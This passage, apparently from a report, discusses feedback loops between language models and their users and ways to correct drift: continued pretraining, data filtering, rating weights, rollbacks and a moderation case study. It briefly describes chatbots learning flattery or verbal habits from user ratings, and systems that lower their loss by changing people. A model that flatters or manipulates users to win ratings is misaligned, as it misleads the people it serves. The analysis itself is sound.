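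The researchers wanted to measure "performative power", the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause with the actions open to it. They tested only a few rearrangements, and Google might be able to shift clicks further in some other way, so their result is a lower bound on that power for the people and searches they studied.

An extension that reworded a chatbot's answers could similarly measure how the wording affects what volunteers write next. The changes would appear only on the volunteers' screens, so they would be less likely than public forum posts to affect other users directly. *Outer Limits* contrasts this approach with an experiment that put undisclosed AI-generated comments in the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without consulting the community, but cautions that keeping changes on volunteers' screens doesn't by itself settle questions of consent and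 deception.

Such an experiment would show that a chatbot can change people's wording, but not how much of an observed change the chatbot caused, which also depends on how many people encountered the wording. If exposure makes a person use a word 10% more often and 30% of people were exposed, direct exposure would explain a rise of about 3%. If the word became 20% more frequent, the other 17 percentage points could come from people copying one another, from external causes, or from stronger effects in everyday use than in the experiment. The researcher would need the company's usage records to estimate exposure well, and its training records to find out whether the model was later trained on the new wording.

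## Correcting drift without locking it in

When usage changes for reasons unrelated to a company's language system, the company should normally update the system to match. But the same update may make the change permanent if the system helped cause it. Often both causes contribute and nobody knows how much each one does, which is a reason to prefer updates that the company can later undo.

### Adapting to external drift

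The simplest remedy is to add recent examples and retrain, but a few new examples won't change the classifier's predictions if old ones far outnumber them. Suppose the message classifier's training set holds 90 old "agent" messages labelled staff conduct and ten from December, eight of them labelled as faults. Staff conduct accounts for 92 of the 100 labels, so the retrained classifier still gets eight of every ten new messages wrong. Each December message would have to count more than 15 times as much as an old one for the classifier to predict a fault.

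The company could instead drop everything older than a fixed window. With ten "agent" messages a month, a one-month window estimates the share about faults with a standard error of 13 percentage points. A four-month window reduces the error to six points, but if the share is rising by ten points a month, the window's average is 15 points below the latest month's share. The old payment and fault examples are still correct, so it makes sense to apply the window only to the "agent" messages.

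Relabelling keeps more data and is easy when the change follows a clear rule. If the company moves refund questions from billing to a new team, it can relabel every old refund message. The old "agent" messages are harder to relabel, because they were about people. Adding the product each customer owns as context would let the company keep both the old labels and the new ones.

Developers often update large language models through continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on recent text instead of starting again. Recent text matters because, according to *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), models lose more accuracy when trained on past web text and tested on future text than the other way around.

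In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with web pages from after each model's training cutoff, then tested them on questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six improved on events after the cutoff, and the average gain was 0.043 on macro-F1. Scores on older events also rose in five of the six, by 0.027 on average, and every model's average score on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of its original.

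These averages hide a good deal of forgetting. On true-or-false questions about older events, the model that improved most, OLMo2-7B, corrected 26.0% of its answers and spoiled 9.3%. Across 191 comparisons, the researchers fitted the line

share of answers lost = 0.60 × share gained + 0.025

An update that corrects 20% of answers would therefore spoil about 14.5%, and one that corrects less than about 6% would spoil more than it corrected. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, especially on true-or-false questions. The result also depends on the data, since only 30–40% of the web addresses in the new crawls had never appeared in an earlier one, and the rest were repeat visits that exposed the models to older material again.

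Longer sequences of updates show what happens without enough reminders. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on web data one month at a time, from May 2013 to July 2024. The table gives its perplexity relative to that of a model trained on all the months together, and lower is better. The last three columns show results for each version on material from its own time.

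| Training method | Older web pages | Current web pages | PyTorch manual | NumPy manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | +8.5% | −1.1% | −0.2% | +7.3% |
| Half new data, half old | +0.7% | +0.7% | +3.3% | +3.9% |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | +0.1% | +4.5% | +12.6% | +3.9% |
| New data, with a penalty for changing important weights | +5.7% | +1.1% | +7.1% | +6.8% |
| Retraining from scratch every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +5.9% | +0.8% |

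Repeating old data nearly eliminated forgetting on general web pages. It also improved results on NumPy, a programming library from the 1990s whose documentation fills many old pages, but worsened them on PyTorch, which dates from 2016 and changes faster. No single mixture therefore suits every subject. With a gradually falling learning rate, the half-and-half method about matched the periodically retrained models on web pages, using 2.6 times less computation.

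A company can also update the model's instructions or the documents that a search step retrieves, without changing the weights. Both updates are quick and easy to reverse. Retrieval doesn't remove the whole problem, though. Öncel and colleagues cite work by Dai, Teehan and Ren in which accuracy on recent news kept declining even when models could look up articles.

Rewriting a model's instructions can make it worse on facts that haven't changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested several ways of updating one model, Qwen3-8B, on facts that changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Rewriting the instructions worked best on the changed facts, with a score of 0.24 out of 1 after the third update. But the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 after the first update to 0.26 after the third. The rewriting procedure was scored only on changed facts,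 so its score didn't reflect damage to the others. Including some unchanged facts in the scoring would be an obvious precaution.

Fine-tuning that pulled the model towards its previous version's answers did worse, halving its score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning gained 1.6 points on the changed facts on average, without a matching loss on the others. The ranking reversed on a noisier task, predicting from a firm's annual report whether its share price would rise. Reinforcement learning made the model worse, while the fine-tuning method reached about 62% accuracy on future years. Adapting quickly seems to help when the new evidence is reliable, and staying close to the previous version when it is noisy, but results from one small model are weak evidence for a general rule.

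### Why recent data can confirm the system's own mistake

All these methods use recent data as evidence of what the system should learn. This fails if the system itself produced the patterns in that data. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a recommender began with unbiased estimates of what users liked. Recommending an item raised the chance of a click by 20%, and withholding it lowered the chance by as much. As it was repeatedly retrained, the recommender learned to predict these altered clicks. Its estimates of users' real interests got steadily worse, until they were about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

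A test on recent clicks would have shown no problem, because the recommender was predicting those clicks well. A better test uses data that the system had little chance to influence, such as messages from a randomly chosen group of customers without the system. Waiting for complaints is risky because the effects of a loop may become visible only after long use, as Fybish and Susnjak point out.

### Ways to weaken the loop

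Training on fresh human text pulls a model back towards human usage, so one remedy is to protect a supply of it. An archive from before chatbots is cheap and uncontaminated, but it lacks the word senses that have appeared since. New text includes them but costs money, and the people who write it may use a chatbot or have picked up its vocabulary. The archive is probably more useful as a record of how common each word was at a given date than as training data.

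Developers can also keep provenance records, which list each document's source, its date and whether a model wrote or edited it, and use them to exclude or limit generated text. Keeping these records is easy for a developer's own model outputs but much harder for text from the web. Some companies watermark their models' text with a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, but heavy editing can destroy the pattern, and text from other companies' models may have no watermark.

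Without a record of which pages are AI-written, the developer has to rely on a detector. Suppose 100 of 1,000 web pages are AI-written, and the detector catches 80 of these while wrongly flagging nine human pages. Removing the flagged pages reduces the AI-written share from 10% to 2.2%. The 20 AI-written pages that remain are the hardest to detect, and may well come from the newest models. Filtering also doesn't address AI's influence on people who now use words like "delve" on their own.

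When drift comes through ratings, a developer can give them less weight. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, a lower weight hurt helpfulness less but also brought in fewer hearts. A lower weight also does not stop a habit from compounding. If ratings alone had caused the verbal habit that reached 77% of answers after 20 rounds, halving their weight would only have delayed reaching that level until round 40.

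OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so ignoring ratings would waste information. A developer could use ratings to choose which conversations people should review, and let the reviewers decide what to reward. This is slower and costs more per example, and reviewers have their own tastes.

A penalty for departing from a reference model limits how far any one habit can spread. Habits can still compound if the reference is the previous version of the model. Always using the original model prevents this but leaves the deployed model more and more out of date. With either reference, the penalty doesn't distinguish a bad habit from a new word sense. Li and colleagues found that penalizing changes to important weights reduced forgetting by about a third but made the model much worse on the fast-changing PyTorch manual.

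A company can also vary its chatbot's wording deliberately. If the chatbot uses "delve", "explore" and "look into" about as often as people do, it doesn't push users towards any of them. The company can also randomise between models, using the stable mixtures that Farina and Perdomo study. They show that if the model's influence is weak (εL/μ at most 1), averaging the parameters of a suitable mixture gives a single stable model, so the company can eventually stop randomising. If the influence is strong, it has to keep the mixture, and two customers with the same problem may get different treatment. That may be acceptable for phrasing but is hard to defend for decisions about who gets banned. A stable mixture isn't necessarily a good one, and varied wording doesn't guarantee varied content, since a chatbot can give the same advice in many different words.

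### Anticipating the model's effect

The remedies so far make the loop weaker. Another family of methods measures how people respond to small changes in the model and takes the response into account. Lee and Zrnic analyse a version that works as follows:

1. Choose a random direction in which to change the model's parameters.
2. Deploy a model moved slightly in that direction to half the population, and one moved equally far the other way to the other half.
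3. Compare the two models' losses on the data that each of them induced.
4. Move the main model towards the better one, and repeat.

In the loan example, ordinary retraining stops at a forecast of 75% for applicants with a good record. Suppose the lender instead shows half of them a forecast of 73% and the other half 77%. The average squared error is 0.1897 for the first group and 0.1857 for the second, so the lender raises the forecast, and further rounds move it towards the optimum of 83.3%. But the difference between the errors is so small that the lender needs about 46,000 loans in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and must wait to see who repays.

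Larger models also need more rounds. When the risk is convex and the optimum is fixed, Lee and Zrnic's bound on the average excess loss after T rounds is proportional to d/√T, where d is the number of parameters. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs 100 times as many rounds for the same guarantee. The method might suit a routing threshold or the weights on a few reward signals, but a language model has far too many weights.

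An alternative is to deploy a range of models first, use the results to estimate the distribution map D(θ), and then optimise against that estimate without further deployments. The range is essential because one usually can't infer a model's effect from its records alone. The estimate can still be wrong because there is too little data or because it assumes the wrong form for people's reactions, and more data fixes only the first problem. Most experiments in this field add artificial reactions to existing datasets. Kehrenberg and colleagues attribute this partly to how slowly people react in practice, since a bank's customers may take years to change their finances.

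A developer who has estimated the strength of the feedback can sometimes subtract its effect. In Hardt's model of approval scores, with a signal of 1 and feedback b = 0.9, the score settles at 10 under plain retraining. If the developer estimates b as 0.8 and subtracts 0.8 times the current score from each recorded approval, the remaining feedback is 0.1 and the score settles at 1.11. A rough estimate is enough to remove most of the exaggeration. The subtraction fails if the system has changed readers' underlying tastes, because the changed tastes look like part of the signal.

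Unlike subtraction, the two optimising methods look for the model with the lowest loss, so they risk choosing one that lowers its loss by changing people, as in the lender's case. If a chatbot's loss were its share of thumbs-down ratings, they would favour whichever version made users easier to please. Anyone using these methods on a chatbot should measure the loss by something users' moods can't affect, such as whether the code it writes passes its tests.

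### How fast repairs work and what they leave behind

OpenAI has used all four of the common emergency repairs, some for GPT-4o's flattery and others for the goblins.

| Repair | Speed in OpenAI's cases | Effect on the cause | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction patch | The same night | None | The habit in the weights |
| Rollback | About 24 hours | Withdraws the faulty version but leaves the training process as it was | Ratings and text from the faulty version |
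| Removing a reward | Only in models trained afterwards | Removes it | Habits already learned or copied into training data |
| Filtering training data | Only in models trained afterwards | Closes one path | Other sources of the habit |

A company will usually need both a fast repair and a slow one. A patch or rollback protects current users but doesn't fix the cause of the drift. Changing the rewards or data protects the next model, but the change can come a generation late, as it did with GPT-5.5.

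A patch can also be much broader than the fault. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, the instruction for Codex banned talk of goblins, gremlins, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless clearly relevant to the request. One user reported that the creatures kept appearing after an update. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, which makes it easy to see how much of the habit the patch was hiding.

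Filtering by word also removes good examples. Deleting every example with "frog" from GPT-5.5's training data would have removed mostly good text. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together and hasn't published their separate effects, so it isn't clear how much the filtering added.

Rollback also withdraws every improvement in the update, a drawback missing from the table. Smaller updates reduce this loss. Öncel and colleagues found that storing an update in a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA) worked about as well as changing the whole model, if the set was large enough. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so a developer can remove one update and keep the rest.

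### A word with two meanings in a moderation system

Suppose a platform's filter removes posts that call people "vermin". A popular game then makes the word an affectionate name for teammates, but commenters on news stories still use it to abuse migrants. In one week the platform receives 1,000 posts with the word. Of these, 800 come from the gaming forum, where 760 are friendly and 40 hostile. The other 200 come from the news comments, where 20 are harmless and 180 hostile.

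| Policy | Harmless posts removed | Hostile posts left up | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the old label and remove every post | 780 | 0 | 780 |
| Follow majority use and allow every post | 0 | 220 | 220 |
| Use context and remove only in news comments | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Labeling by majority use produces fewer total errors than keeping the old label, but only because gamers post more. It exposes migrants to all 180 hostile news comments because of a joke on another part of the site. If leaving up a hostile post does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as wrongly removing a post, the old label is better than majority use. Labeling by context is better than both unless that ratio exceeds 19.

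Enforcing the old label also hides its errors. If the platform removes every post containing the word and retrains only on posts that stayed up, the training data never includes the friendly sense. A moderator who reviewed 50 randomly chosen removals would find about 39 harmless ones, so a small sample would reveal the problem.

The context rule creates a feedback loop of its own, because it gives abusive users a reason to move to the gaming forum. If half of the hostile news comments move there, the filter leaves 130 hostile posts up on the forum and total errors rise to 150. The platform can detect this shift by labelling 100 of the forum's "vermin" posts each week, because the number of hostile posts in the sample would rise from about five to about 15. It could then give the filter more context, such as the rest of the conversation or whether the target replied in kind. That takes more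 computation and private data, and it still leaves hard cases, such as a gamer who uses the usually friendly word to bully a teammate.

### Whether to follow a change the system helped cause

The strongest argument for following changed usage is that the people who use a word are the highest authority on its meaning. "Broadcast" once meant scattering seed and got its modern sense from radio, and nobody thinks that change should have been resisted. A system that keeps the old sense of a word misunderstands its users and serves them badly. Its developers would also have to decide which period's English is correct, and older texts overrepresent the people who were published then. A policy of resisting only the changes the system itself caused may be impossible to apply, because separating the system's share of a change from everyone else's is so hard.

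One argument for resisting drift is that a chatbot repeats its habits to millions of people, while a person who overuses a word influences only a few friends. The chatbot's habit may also exist only because of a badly designed reward. Hardly any players in the picture-guessing experiment noticed the vocabulary they were picking up, so the fact that they adopted it is weak evidence that they preferred it. If the developer then treats the new usage as the standard, an accident becomes the target for the next model. The argument is even stronger for tastes and beliefs. For example, if a company's chatbot has taught people to expect flattery, the company can't honestly cite that expectation as a reason to flatter them.

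Resisting drift also affects how people use language, however. In the two-equation example, human use of a word had risen from 10 to 17.4 per million when the developer removed the training bias. If the developer then held the model at 10, people would drift back, reaching 13.6 after 14 rounds. That is as much an influence on their language as the original push. A model that matched current human use wouldn't push people in either direction, but it would leave the earlier effect in place. Which is better depends on whether the change made anyone worse off, and for a stock word like "delve" it probably didn't.

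Much of the disagreement disappears if the developer treats understanding and speaking separately. A chatbot should learn what "agent" or "vermin" means to the person writing as soon as it has good evidence, whatever caused the change, because the purpose of reading a message is to find out what its writer meant. But it doesn't have to use the new sense itself, or use it more often than people do. It can adopt new usage slowly, and mainly from speakers who have had little contact with the chatbot, though it will then sound a little old-fashioned.

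A moderation filter can't neatly separate interpreting a post from deciding what to do with it, because its classification is the decision. When a platform decides how the filter should treat a word, it should give more weight to the people the word is aimed at than to a count of posts, and it should set a date to review the decision.
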